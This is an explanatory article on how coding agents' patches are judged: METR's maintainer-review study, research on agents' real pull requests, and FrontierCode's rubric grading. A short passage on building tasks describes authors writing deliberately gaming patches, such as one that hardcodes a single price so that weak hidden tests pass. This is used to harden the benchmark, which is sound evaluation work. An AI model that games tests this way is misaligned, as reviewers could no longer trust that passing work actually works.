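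Andrei Maxim, a Ruby developer, told LeadDev that he gives a model a task, lets it run and then checks the result, so a measure of what it gets right half the time doesn't match his work. He was criticizing time horizons in general, but his point also applies to this experiment. Someone who will read the patch anyway would want to know how long it takes to fix. METR suggests a study comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch.

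Joel Becker, one of the researchers, has played down the result, arguing that even a gap of two to ten times closes quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. At that pace, the sevenfold difference in Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon would close in about eight to 17 months. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came out in September 2025, so by Becker's reckoning later models may already have reached a 50-minute horizon under maintainer review.

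### No repeat on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. METR's *Notes* page, where it publishes informal research, lists no replication with them up to mid-November.

The newest model in METR's study passed about two-thirds of the sample. Vals AI has since reported that Claude Opus 5 solves about 97% of SWE-bench Verified, with rates between 90% and 100% depending on the length of the task. When nearly every patch passes, test scores no longer distinguish good models, and the result of a new study would depend almost entirely on the maintainers' decisions. Contamination would complicate such a study, because a model that has memorized the golden patch can submit code a maintainer has already approved.

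Several newer studies look at real pull requests instead. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers five projects from January to June 2025, when some of the models in METR's experiment were current. The projects merged 41% of the pull requests from coding agents and 80% of those from people. When a reviewer other than the author had approved a request, they merged 95% of the agents' and 96% of the people's. Without such approval, they merged 12% of the agents' and 61% of the people's.

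These were real decisions, unlike METR's, and they are consistent with its finding. But the 41% doesn't measure the same thing as METR's merge rates. The pull requests weren't SWE-bench patches, the study didn't restrict them to code that had passed a fixed set of tests, and people may give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves.

A merge doesn't prove that a patch is good, because maintainers miss problems too. The study examined 30 merged fixes that were supposed to make a program faster, and nine of them brought no significant improvement on the main workload or made it slower. A maintainer's approval is still a better sign than passing SWE-bench's tests that a project will accept a patch.

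*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed developers who used Claude Code in mid-2026, including with Claude Fable 5. In the week before they switched to a newer model, they got 94.5% of their pull requests merged within seven days. But in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the person who opened them, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. These developers were mostly accepting their own agents' work, so the high merge rate is weak evidence that an independent maintainer would have merged it.

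The data company Snorkel AI (2026) comes closer to METR's question with its Senior SWE-Bench, which counts what it calls "tasteful" solutions. In July, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place at 34.7%. Each succeeded on 33 tasks, only 13 of which were common to all three. The newest models therefore still fell short of at least one standard stricter than passing tests, though on different tasks from METR's. It is still unknown how many of their SWE-bench patches the maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest would accept.

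## Why maintainers rejected patches that passed the tests

When maintainers in METR's experiment rejected a patch, they chose the main reason from three options. "Core functionality" meant the patch didn't properly fix the issue or had bugs of its own. "Breaks other code" meant it damaged another part of the project. "Code quality" covered code that was long-winded or didn't follow the project's standards. METR labelled a rejection "other" if nobody had documented the reason.

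Two of those three reasons describe code that doesn't work, so style explains only part of the gap between test scores and merge rates. The Decoder quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. It is hard to say how large that chunk is, because METR shows the mix for each model in a bar chart and gives no percentages for the separate reasons in its text.

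One press summary attributed the rejections to "style, scope, and regression safety". Style falls under METR's code quality category, and regression safety is roughly its "breaks other code". But METR did not record scope (whether a patch does more or less than the issue asked) as a reason. The summary also leaves out core functionality, which METR ranks as the most serious of its three reasons, so a reader would assume that the rejected patches had at least fixed the bug.

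### What the faults look like

The SymPy patch that stopped a crash by turning off a check has a core functionality fault. It passed SWE-bench's tests, but it made SymPy accept invalid points.

The grader catches a fault like this only if whoever wrote the original fix thought to test for it. METR's 2025 trial included a task from Hypothesis, a Python library that generates test data. The task was to make Hypothesis generate data for a type alias, which is a new name for an existing type. Users can register their own method of generating data for an alias, so the human fix checks for one first. The agent's patch ignored registered methods and always used the underlying type. It failed only because two of the project's tests happened to cover this case.

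One example of code that breaks something else comes from *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), which collected real pull requests from users of Claude Code. A reviewer on one of PyTorch's projects complained that the code contained hallucinations and "more importantly breaks the UI".

Simon Ritter of Azul told LeadDev that maintainers in METR's study rarely rejected patches for breaking other code, which he took as a sign that patches that pass the grader work for the project. His reading may be too generous, because the maintainers had no working continuous integration and had to spot any breakage by reading the code. SWE-bench's grader might also have missed it, since it runs only some of each project's test files.

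The clearest example of poor quality in working code comes from stdlib, a large JavaScript library that was also in METR's 2025 trial. The agent had to write a function that cuts a string by visible characters, so that an emoji stored as several joined symbols stays in one piece. METR found that the agent's version behaved identically to the human one, which had 26 test cases. But stdlib already had a function for counting visible characters, `numGraphemeClusters`, and the agent wrote its own code instead of using it, the same kind of duplication as in the shop example. It also added redundant checks on the inputs.

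Reviewers of real pull requests raise this sort of point fairly often. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something that already existed elsewhere in the project. In one, the reviewer suggested that the documentation an agent was editing feature a different function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's automatic method misses many such references. Such references were more common in larger projects, and pull requests from people showed a similar pattern.

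METR asked for only one main reason per rejection. If a patch had a bug and was also untidy, the chart counts it once, presumably under the bug, so it can't show how often the maintainers saw untidy code. It also doesn't separate style problems that a maintainer would insist on fixing from those they might have accepted at another time. Lu and colleagues try to make this distinction in FrontierCode by treating only some criteria as "hard stops".

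### How the mix changed between models

Each bar in METR's chart covers all the patches a model submitted, including those that failed the tests. So when a model improves, some patches that would have failed the tests are instead counted as failing the review.

This probably happened between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model passed the tests on 51 issues instead of 30, and maintainers accepted many more of its patches but also flagged more core functionality faults. That doesn't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote worse code, because the maintainers had 21 more patches to review, some of them presumably for issues the older model had failed.

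Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on nine more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but METR saw minimal improvement in the share of patches that maintainers accepted. Patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on quality. A project still couldn't merge them, but it would have had less to repair. Merge rates alone don't show this progress, which is another weakness in Entropic Thoughts' argument that the models had stopped improving.

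Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had nearly the same number of passing patches (60 and 63), and METR describes the improvement between them as mostly in code quality. Andrei Maxim, the Ruby developer quoted by LeadDev, thinks models like Claude 4.5 Sonnet have largely stopped failing on core functionality. METR's description is consistent with his view but weaker.

GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude 4 Opus on 60, so their test scores showed no meaningful difference. But METR found GPT-5 "substantially weaker at code quality than Anthropic models".

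These shifts are suggestive at best. Each model had 30 to 63 passing patches, which METR divided among acceptance and four kinds of rejection, so some categories may contain only a handful. A few decisions by one strict maintainer could have changed the pattern for a model.

### METR's earlier trial, fault by fault

METR's August 2025 trial gives numbers for each kind of fault, though for far fewer patches. It used 18 issues, 15 from stdlib and three from Hypothesis, that had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve. The human-written solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the March 2026 sample.

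Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues in a basic harness. METR's staff checked 15 of its patches for five kinds of fault and counted a patch as mergeable only if it had none. Every patch had at least one fault, and a patch could have several, so the numbers below add up to more than 15.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
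| Too few tests | 10 | 4 |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problems | 7 | 2 |

METR left two of the failing patches out of the documentation count because their tasks didn't need any.

The tests separated working code from broken code fairly well, but were much less informative about the other four faults, which were common in both passing and failing patches. Only four patches passed, so the exact numbers are weak evidence.

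In the March 2026 study, METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, but the same instruction alone wouldn't have made the four passing patches mergeable. All 15 patches had at least three of the five faults, so each of the four would still have had at least two. METR doesn't mention a similar exemption for documentation in the later study, though a 17-line bug fix usually needs less documentation than a new library function.

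Instructions don't always prevent these faults. The trial's instructions told the agent to run the project's formatting checks, but three of the four passing patches still had formatting or typing errors. METR suggests that some of the faults look easy to prevent, for example by telling an agent that it forgot the documentation, but a mergeable patch has to avoid all five at once, which is harder than avoiding any one of them.

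METR estimated an average repair time of 42 minutes for all 15 patches and 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. The string-cutting function would take 15 minutes, the shortest estimate for any passing patch. These are rough guesses by METR's staff, who compared each patch with the human version and didn't ask the projects' maintainers. METR cautions that stdlib and Hypothesis are mature projects with unusually high standards. A small team writing a program for its own use might have accepted some of this code unchanged.

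One patch had faults in its tests, documentation and formatting, but the main way its behaviour differed from the human version wasn't clearly a mistake. The task was to write a function that runs a given operation on every item in a list. The agent's function returned the list afterwards, while the human's returned nothing. No test checked this, and METR's reviewer couldn't tell from the instructions which was right, whereas a maintainer can simply decide.

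### Agents' pull requests in real projects

Most of the evidence from outside METR comes from AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub between January and July 2025. Researchers usually study the pull requests to projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

Agents appear to do better there than in METR's experiment. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests from agents. The rate ranged from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. Codex opened about two-thirds of the requests, which raises the average. These figures count requests still open as not merged. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) excludes them, which raises Copilot's rate to 55% and Codex's to 86%. The rate for people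 was 83%.

Agents and people may attempt different work, so Watanabe and colleagues matched 567 Claude Code pull requests with 567 that the same developers had made without it in the same projects. The projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code requests and 91.0% of the others, a modest difference.

Bug fixes, the kind of task closest to SWE-bench, are merged less often than most other kinds. Ehsani and colleagues found that 64% were merged, compared with 84% of documentation changes. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) excluded Codex and found that projects had rejected 46% of the other four agents' fixes.

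This is close to METR's "roughly half", but the two figures measure different things. Every patch in METR's experiment addressed an issue the project had wanted fixed, and the code was as it stood before the fix. Maintainers therefore had little reason to call a patch unwanted or a duplicate. In real projects, these are common reasons for closing pull requests.

Ehsani and colleagues read 600 rejected pull requests and found that 142 were duplicates and 24 added features the project didn't want. Another 228 had received no meaningful attention from a person. A further 133 (22%) were rejected for faults in the code; 99 of these had failed an automated build or test, and the other 34 were incorrect or incomplete. Those 34 are the nearest equivalent to METR's core functionality rejections, because METR's maintainers saw only patches that had passed their tests, apart from a small side check.

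Other researchers have sorted rejected pull requests in much the same way, but their results vary widely. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers projects with at least 500 stars. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers code that sets up servers and networks, and includes a manual check of 60 rejected requests, all from kinds of change that projects accept less often.

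| Study | Rejected agent requests read | No reason found | Faulty code or failed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | 64% | 4% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 69% | 2% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 38% | 22% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33% | 36% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 49% | 17% |
| *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* | 60 | 45% | 10% |

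Much of the variation probably comes from what the researchers counted as evidence. Nakashima and colleagues looked for reasons in the review discussion, so if a project's tests failed and someone closed the request without comment, they would have recorded no reason. Peralta and colleagues would have counted the failed tests as the agent's fault. The 2% doesn't show that agents' code is nearly always sound, nor does the 36% show that bad code is the usual reason for rejection.

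Maintainers often don't explain why they reject people's pull requests either. Nakashima and colleagues also read 109 rejected requests from people, and 62% had no stated reason.

The remaining reasons often have little to do with the quality of the code. Devin can close its own pull requests after a week without activity, and inactivity explained 32% of its rejections in Nakashima and colleagues' sample. Abujadallah and colleagues found 23 fixes that were never merged because the agent had failed or become unreachable. Some pull requests were only experiments. In others, the agent solved the wrong problem. Maintainers of the messaging program Mattermost closed a technically correct pull request because it didn't address the slow parts of the program that mattered.

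Scope appears as a reason here, though METR didn't record it. One maintainer replied to an agent's pull request, "This is a LOT to review", and asked for smaller ones. Nakashima and colleagues found that about 1.5% of the agents' rejected requests were too large, compared with none of those from people. Agents have less opportunity to make this mistake on SWE-bench Verified, where most fixes are short.

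Few maintainers say they are rejecting a request because an AI wrote it. The infrastructure study found this reason in four of its 60 cases. But it also found that projects were 6 to 12 percentage points less likely to merge requests that disclosed an agent's involvement, and the type of change didn't explain the gap. The disclosed requests may have been worse in some way the study didn't measure, or maintainers may be stricter with code they know an AI wrote. The second possibility is a good reason for METR to have hidden who wrote its patches.

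### Repairs before merging

A rejection in METR's experiment was a request for changes, so the changes people make to agents' pull requests before merging them are a better comparison than outright rejections.

Watanabe and colleagues found that 45% of the merged Claude Code pull requests had changed after the first version, compared with 42% of those made without Claude Code. Bug fixes were the most common revision to the Claude Code requests, appearing in 48% of those revised, ahead of documentation (29%), restructuring (27%) and style (23%). A request could need more than one type of revision.

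Peralta and colleagues report less repair work, and of a different kind. Reviewers requested or made changes in only 56 of 364 merged requests (15%), and these changes usually concerned missing tests, the set-up of automated checks or the project's conventions. Peralta and colleagues counted only changes that involved a reviewer, whereas Watanabe and colleagues counted any later change, including improvements the author made before anyone else had looked at the code.

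Two further studies, both summarised by Farrag, examined reviewers' comments. Haider and Zimmermann (2026) sorted comments on agents' pull requests by theme. The most common theme was whether the code worked, followed by restructuring, documentation and style. Hindi and colleagues (2026) found that functional failures dominated among rejected pull requests that had received review comments. That fits METR's finding that maintainers objected to more than style.

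It also differs from older research on code written by people. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) found that most of the defects reviewers caught made the code harder to understand or change but didn't affect its visible behavior. This difference doesn't establish that agents make more functional errors than people do, because Haider and Zimmermann had no human-written pull requests to compare with, and the two studies may have classified the same complaint differently.

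## How FrontierCode grades a patch

The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's tasks recorded their standards for each task in a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The benchmark launched with roughly 3,000 criteria, about 20 per task.

### What the agent receives

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ program that checks whether data files follow a specified format. The program prints warnings from many places in its code, and the agent must write a single new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for all of them. The function must add the prefix "warning:" itself and send the text to standard error (a channel for messages, separate from a program's normal output), whether or not the user has asked for detailed output.

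The request is only a few lines long and is followed by the project's guidelines on tests, linting (automatic checks for formatting and suspicious code) and style. These resemble the AGENTS.md files that many projects keep for coding agents. For jsonschema, the guidelines include instructions for building and formatting the code, a request to test anything that existing tests don't cover, and the names of the testing tools. The style section only specifies which version of the code the agent should work from.

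Lu and colleagues deliberately kept the requests short, at about a third of the length of SWE-bench Pro's. The agent has to work out what the maintainer wants from the same material a human contributor would have. This puts the agent at a slight disadvantage, because a human contributor can also ask the maintainer questions. According to Epoch AI, the agent works alone in a container, an isolated environment with a copy of the project, and the grading software then takes whatever patch the agent has produced.

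FrontierCode's maintainers picked its tasks by hand from chains of related pull requests and from informal requests, whereas researchers collected SWE-bench's tasks automatically, each from a single merged pull request. FrontierCode's tasks cover 12 programming languages, compared with four in SWE-bench Pro.

### The six criteria

| Criterion | How the software checks it | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
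| Behaviour: does the patch solve the problem? | Adds hidden test files to the project, runs them and removes them again | Every test passes |
| Regressions: does anything else break? | Runs a command, for example the project's existing tests | The command reports no error |
| Build and lint: does the code build and meet the formatting rules? | Runs a command, for example the project's formatter | The command reports no error |
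| The agent's own tests: do they detect the problem? | Runs them on the code from before the fix | The tests fail |
| Scope: does the patch change only what it needs to? | Compares the changes with limits on files, size and location | The changes stay within the limits |
| Code quality: is the code readable, well designed and in keeping with the project? | Has a language model read the changes against written instructions | The model's mark reaches a set threshold |

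The behaviour and regression checks do the same job as SWE-bench's two groups of tests. METR's reviewers would have put most of what the other four checks cover under "code quality", except for missing tests, which METR told them to overlook.

Lu and colleagues prefer ordinary tests wherever they can check a requirement, and use a language model for more subjective qualities such as readability or a preferred design. In the shop example, a model could check for the duplicate helper by reading the code, given an instruction such as "the patch uses `clean_number` and does not write its own version". However, a model can misread code or grade the same patch differently if asked again.

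### Tests that have to fail

Developers who fix a bug often add a test that reproduces it, so that nobody reintroduces the bug without noticing. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at Google also wanted such a test in patches written by AI agents, because it gave them more confidence in the fix.

An agent can easily write a test that doesn't check its fix. Suppose the agent in the shop example adds a test that reads an order priced at "1200", without the comma. The test would pass with or without the fix, since only prices with commas caused the crash.

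FrontierCode catches this with what Lu and colleagues call a reverse-classical test. The software runs the tests from the agent's patch on the original code, without the fix, and they have to fail. A test with the price "1,200" counts because it crashes on the old code, while the one with "1200" passes and so does not count. The SWE-bench researchers used the same logic to choose their tasks, and FrontierCode also applies it to the agent's work.

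However, a test can fail on the old code just because it calls a function that the patch adds. If the agent's test calls `remove_commas`, which exists only in its own patch, it will fail on the original code whatever else it checks. So will any test that calls `LOG_WARNING()` directly, because the old jsonschema has no such function. The check is therefore fairly easy to satisfy for tasks that add something new. It works better for bug fixes, where a test can use functions that already existed.

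The check also can't show that the agent's tests are right about what the program should do. A test that expects "1,200" to mean 12 would fail on the old code too. To catch that mistake, the software would have to run the tests on a correct fix as well.

### Limits on what a patch may touch

Some agents fix the bug and then tidy up three other files on the way. The maintainer has to read all of it, and each extra change might break something. FrontierCode lets the task's author set three types of limit:

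- **Files.** The author can list files that the patch may change, files that it must leave alone, and files that it has to delete, such as an old module that the new code replaces.
- **Size.** The author can cap the number of changed lines, the number of changed files and the net growth of the code. A patch that replaces 30 lines with 30 others changes a good deal of code but adds nothing to the net growth.
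- **Location.** A language model checks where in a file the changes fall, or what sort of changes they are. The author might require, for example, that they all stay inside one function.

The limits on files and size are exact, so they give the same result every time, but they can reject a good patch if their author didn't think of that solution. In the shop example, a sensible author might allow changes only to the accounts file and its tests and cap the patch at 40 lines. A contributor could reasonably decide to remove the commas earlier, in the code that loads the price list, and that fix would fail the limit on files.

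### Adapting the tests to the patch

Hidden tests have the same weakness. For example, in SWE-bench Verified's pylint task, they accept a fix only if it uses the function name `get_annotation`. SWE-bench Pro avoids this by giving the agent the names to use. FrontierCode's short requests omit the names, so its grader must work with whatever names the agent chooses.

For complex tasks, FrontierCode uses a tool called mutagent, in which a language model reads the agent's patch and edits the hidden tests to fit it. For example, if the tests call `get_annotation` but the agent named its function `find_annotation`, the model changes the name in the tests. Mutagent can also edit the program instead, for instance by making `get_annotation` a second name for the agent's function. The tests then run as usual, and their results determine whether the patch passes, so the language model doesn't judge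 whether the code works.

This is safer than asking a language model for a verdict, but it still relies on the model to judge which differences are superficial. The wording of an error message is usually superficial, but in the jsonschema task the maintainer asked for the prefix "warning:", so a model that adapted the tests to accept "caution:" would let a wrong patch through. Editing the program is even riskier because a careless edit might fix the agent's bug, though Lu and colleagues describe the edits as surgical.

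### From rubric to score

Each criterion is either a blocker, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, or a non-blocker, which makes the patch better but wouldn't necessarily hold it up. A run is one attempt by the agent at one task. It passes if its patch meets every blocker and scores 0 if it misses even one. For a run that passes:

score = total weight of the criteria it meets ÷ total weight of all the criteria

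Here is an invented rubric for the shop task, with weights that add up to 100.

| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reads orders and refunds with commas correctly | Blocker | 30 |
| Passes the existing tests and the lint checks | Blocker | 15 |
| Includes a test that fails on the old code | Blocker | 10 |
| Changes only the accounts file and its tests | Blocker | 15 |
| Uses `clean_number` | Non-blocker | 20 |
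| Has clear names and comments | Non-blocker | 10 |

Suppose an agent attempts the task five times.

| Run | What was wrong with the patch | Weight met | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | Wrote a duplicate helper | 80 | 80% |
| 3 | Wrote a duplicate helper with unclear names | 70 | 70% |
| 4 | Forgot refunds | 70 | 0% |
| 5 | Reformatted an unrelated file | 85 | 0% |

Three of the five runs pass, so the pass rate is 60%. The score is the average of the last column, 50%. Runs 3 and 4 meet criteria of the same total weight, but run 4 scores 0 because the criterion it misses is a blocker.

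Pass rate and score can rank agents differently. An agent that passes four runs out of five but never meets a non-blocker has a pass rate of 80% and a score of 56%. One that passes three out of five and meets every non-blocker in those three has 60% for both. The first agent is the better choice for someone who wants as many usable patches as possible, but someone who cares more about code quality might prefer the second.

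Cognition ran each model five times on every task, because a model rarely writes the same patch twice. It repeated this at every reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before and while it acts. With 150 tasks, that is 750 runs for each effort. Cognition averaged the results at each effort and published the best average. This raises every model's score a little, because some of the differences between efforts are luck, and a model with more effort settings has more chances of getting a high average by luck.

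Cognition grouped the tasks by difficulty into three overlapping sets, and each model has an average for each set. Diamond contains the 50 hardest tasks, Main the 100 hardest, and Extended all 150.

The launch post doesn't give the weights, but Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives a score range for version 2.0 of the benchmark, which the company runs itself. A patch that meets every blocker scores between 70% and 100%, depending on the non-blockers. Blockers with 70% of the total weight, as in the shop rubric, would produce exactly that range. Readers can also use the range to estimate the pass rate from an average score. An average of 42%, for example, implies that between 42% and 60% of the runs passed. This is useful when a chart shows only the score, as Epoch AI's does for version 1.1.

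Evaluators can run the same tasks and rubrics in different ways. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times instead of five and uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to judge the criteria that need a language model. It also includes FrontierCode 2.0 in two indexes, with different rules for an agent that runs out of time. It scores such a run 0 in its index for coding agents, but in its general index of models it grades the code as the agent left it, so an agent that had finished the fix and was still checking its work could get full marks.

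### A correct patch that scores zero

Claude Opus 4.8's patch for the jsonschema task failed a blocker, even though it made the requested change and prints exactly what it should. The task is to find every place where the program prints a warning and replace the old code with a call to the new function.

The trouble came from warnings that run over several lines. The rubric requires the whole message to go through the new function, along these lines:

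```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Other files may need them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line only, and sent the rest straight to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may need them.\n";
```

The user sees the same text either way, because `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to standard error too. But the second version is correct only while that stays true. If the project later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to also save each warning to a file, the file would contain only the first line of each long warning, and whoever made the change would have no reason to expect this.

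There is a good case for refusing to merge the patch over this. The request was to "encapsulate all warning logs", which means keeping the details of how warnings work in one place so that the rest of the program doesn't depend on them. Claude Opus 4.8's patch leaves those details scattered over the program, so it does only part of what the maintainer wanted. A maintainer who merged it would have to find all the stray lines later, which the new function was supposed to make unnecessary.

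The same fault has appeared elsewhere. CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) describes a bug in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. The right fix was to return an error to the calling code and have that code tolerate it. Every agent instead suppressed the error at its source. The result was much the same in practice, but the calling code could no longer detect the error.

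On the other hand, according to the request, warnings always go to standard error. An agent that reads "always" literally has some excuse for treating the two streams as one. The guidelines also don't cover long messages. Lu and colleagues say style and readability problems are usually non-blockers, and some maintainers would put this one in that category. Others would correct the lines themselves and merge the patch, which would take a few minutes at most.

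The maintainer seems to have the stronger case, at least on whether to merge the patch as it stands. The new function had one purpose, and the patch partly defeats it. But a score of 0 describes the patch poorly, because code that doesn't compile or that deletes the user's files also gets 0. METR's reviewers, by contrast, could reject a patch and still record that it was 90% of the way there.

### How maintainers and Cognition build a task

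The tasks at launch came from 36 repositories, including Mattermost and Celery, which runs background jobs for Python programs. Each task took its maintainer more than 40 hours, so the 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours in total, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

Much of that time went into checking the rubric, which is harder than checking a test. A test has to separate right patches from wrong ones, so its author can check it one patch at a time. A rubric also has to rank working patches by quality, so its author has to compare several patches and see whether the better ones score higher.

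The author first writes down the reason for each criterion. Then, playing a lazy or dishonest programmer, they write a wrong or unfinished patch and see whether it passes. In the shop example, they might make `read_order` return 1,200 for the text "1,200" and crash on every other price with a comma. If the hidden tests use only that price, the patch passes, and the author knows to add more tests. Cognition also uses Devin to look for tricks the author missed.

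Next the author looks for the opposite mistake by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference solution. If that solution fails, the rubric is too strict. This step should expose any limit on which files a patch may change that rules out a good fix in another part of the program.

The author writes four more solutions of varying quality, meant to score from 0 to 100%. If a mediocre solution scores as well as an excellent one, the criteria or their weights need revision.

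The experienced developer who leads the author's small group then reviews the task, usually over several rounds. A researcher from Cognition reviews it again with the leader and the author. Researchers also solve a random selection of tasks themselves to check whether the request is clear and the grading fair. Any reviewer can send a task back, and most tasks go back at least once.

Most of the tests in SWE-bench received far less care than this. The attempts to cheat are especially valuable because they can expose false positives before anyone relies on the scores. The process can't show whether a second maintainer of the same project would choose the same blockers. There is reason to doubt that they would, because METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human-written patches their projects had merged.

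### What version 2.0 changed

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026, with the same grading methods but harder tasks and stricter rubrics. The tasks come from 55% more repositories, which would be about 56 in total, and now include security patches and speed improvements. Artificial Analysis counts 132 tasks.

Version 2.0's tasks also require larger changes. Its reference solutions alter 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, in codebases that are 25% larger. At launch, Lu and colleagues emphasized that FrontierCode's difficulty came from strict rubrics rather than long patches, and noted that its patches were smaller than those in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. In version 2.0, the difficulty comes from both strict rubrics and longer patches.

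Each task also has 43% more blockers. Since a run has to meet all of them, a modest increase can lower scores considerably. An agent that meets each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 60% of its runs with 10 blockers and about 49% with 14. Real blockers aren't independent, because a patch that gets one thing wrong often gets related things wrong, so the true effect is probably smaller. Still, a model's lower score on version 2.0 reflects the longer list of conditions as well as the harder work.

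Cognition also had people and AI agents audit the reference solutions more closely. The audits often found unusual cases that the project's own code handled badly. In one task, an agent found a security hole in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers after a person confirmed it. The reference solution differs from the merged pull request in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, up from 60% in the first version.

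Some of those differences may be minor. But if an audit found a real fault in the merged code and the rubric now has a blocker for it, an exact copy of that code would score 0. FrontierCode's standard for these tasks is therefore higher than the one the maintainers applied, and a patch could fail even if a maintainer would have merged it. The higher standard is sensible for agents, particularly where security is concerned.

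The new blockers put more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. A thoroughness criterion covers behavior that is needed for correctness and that the request doesn't mention, but that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. The clearest example is a bug that occurs in two places when the request describes only one, like the refund bug in the shop example. A thorough agent looks for the other occurrence and fixes both.

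Agents seem to struggle to write complete fixes. In its tests on Kubernetes, CNCF found that incomplete fixes were a bigger problem than incorrect ones.

Cognition uses a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line work, to show how little guessing about the user's wishes other benchmarks require. The agent has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions specify which features to leave out, which unusual inputs to handle and how the grader will test the result, including the required speed (at least 5,000 times that of the original). An agent can do excellent work on such a task without any guessing. People who use coding agents seldom write such detailed instructions, so FrontierCode's short requests are closer to ordinary work.

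But leaving requirements out of the request can make the grading unfair. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified treated tests for features missing from the description as a serious fault, and a thoroughness criterion deliberately checks for something the request leaves out. This is fair if the agent could have worked out the missing requirement from the code, but people will disagree about when that is so. A second copy of the same bug a few lines further down is an easy case, but a copy in another part of the program, maintained by someone else, is harder to judge.

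Thoroughness can also conflict with the limits on scope. An agent that fixes related bugs will change code it wasn't asked to touch, and some maintainers would rather have a small patch for the reported bug and a separate one for the rest. The task's author has to decide whether the patch should include related fixes, and set limits on files and size that allow for that choice. The agent has to guess the author's preference from the request, the guidelines and the code.

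## FrontierCode scores and how far they can be trusted

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led all three of FrontierCode's task sets. It scored 13.4% on Diamond (the 50 hardest tasks), 34.3% on Main (the 100 hardest) and 51.8% on Extended (all 150). On Diamond, Lu and colleagues reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 4.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.8% for Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model. Kimi K2.6 scored 16% on Main and 37% on Extended.

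Every Diamond task also counts towards Main and Extended, so it is hard to see how the models did on the easier tasks without subtracting the Diamond results. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main, or 3,430 points over 100 tasks. The Diamond tasks contributed 670 of those points, which leaves 2,760 for the other 50 tasks, an average of about 55%. The same method gives an average of about 87% for the 50 Extended tasks outside Main.

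| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13% | 4% |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% |
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% |

The lower two rows are estimates, because Cognition may have used a different reasoning effort for each set. Still, the two models scored close together on the easiest tasks, and Opus 4.8's lead was largest on the tasks of middle difficulty, at about 27 points.

Opus 4.8 held the Diamond record for one day. On 9 June Anthropic published the system card (a technical report on a new model) for Claude Fable 5. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing the system card, reports that Fable 5 scored 29.3% on Diamond and 46.3% on Main.

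### Why 13.4% is not an 86.6% rejection rate

Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (24 June 2026) subtracted the top Diamond score from 100 and concluded that maintainers would reject 86.6% of Opus 4.8's pull requests. Hyrax sells a tool that runs its own checks on code before opening a pull request, so a high rejection rate helps its sales pitch.

Subtracting the score from 100% to get the failure rate is a small mistake. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style, so a score of 13.4% doesn't mean that 86.6% of patches failed. The failure rate is 100% minus the pass rate, which Digital Applied lists as 14.5% for Opus 4.8 on Diamond. That means 85.5% of its runs failed, which is close to Hyrax's figure.

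Diamond contains the hardest third of Cognition's tasks, so treating it as typical is the bigger mistake. On the easiest third, Opus 4.8 lost only about 13% of the marks. Neither this figure nor the Diamond one is a rejection rate for the model's pull requests in general, which would depend on what people ask it to do. Even the full set of 150 tasks isn't a random sample of programming work, because maintainers chose them to be challenging. The maintainers also didn't reject these patches themselves.

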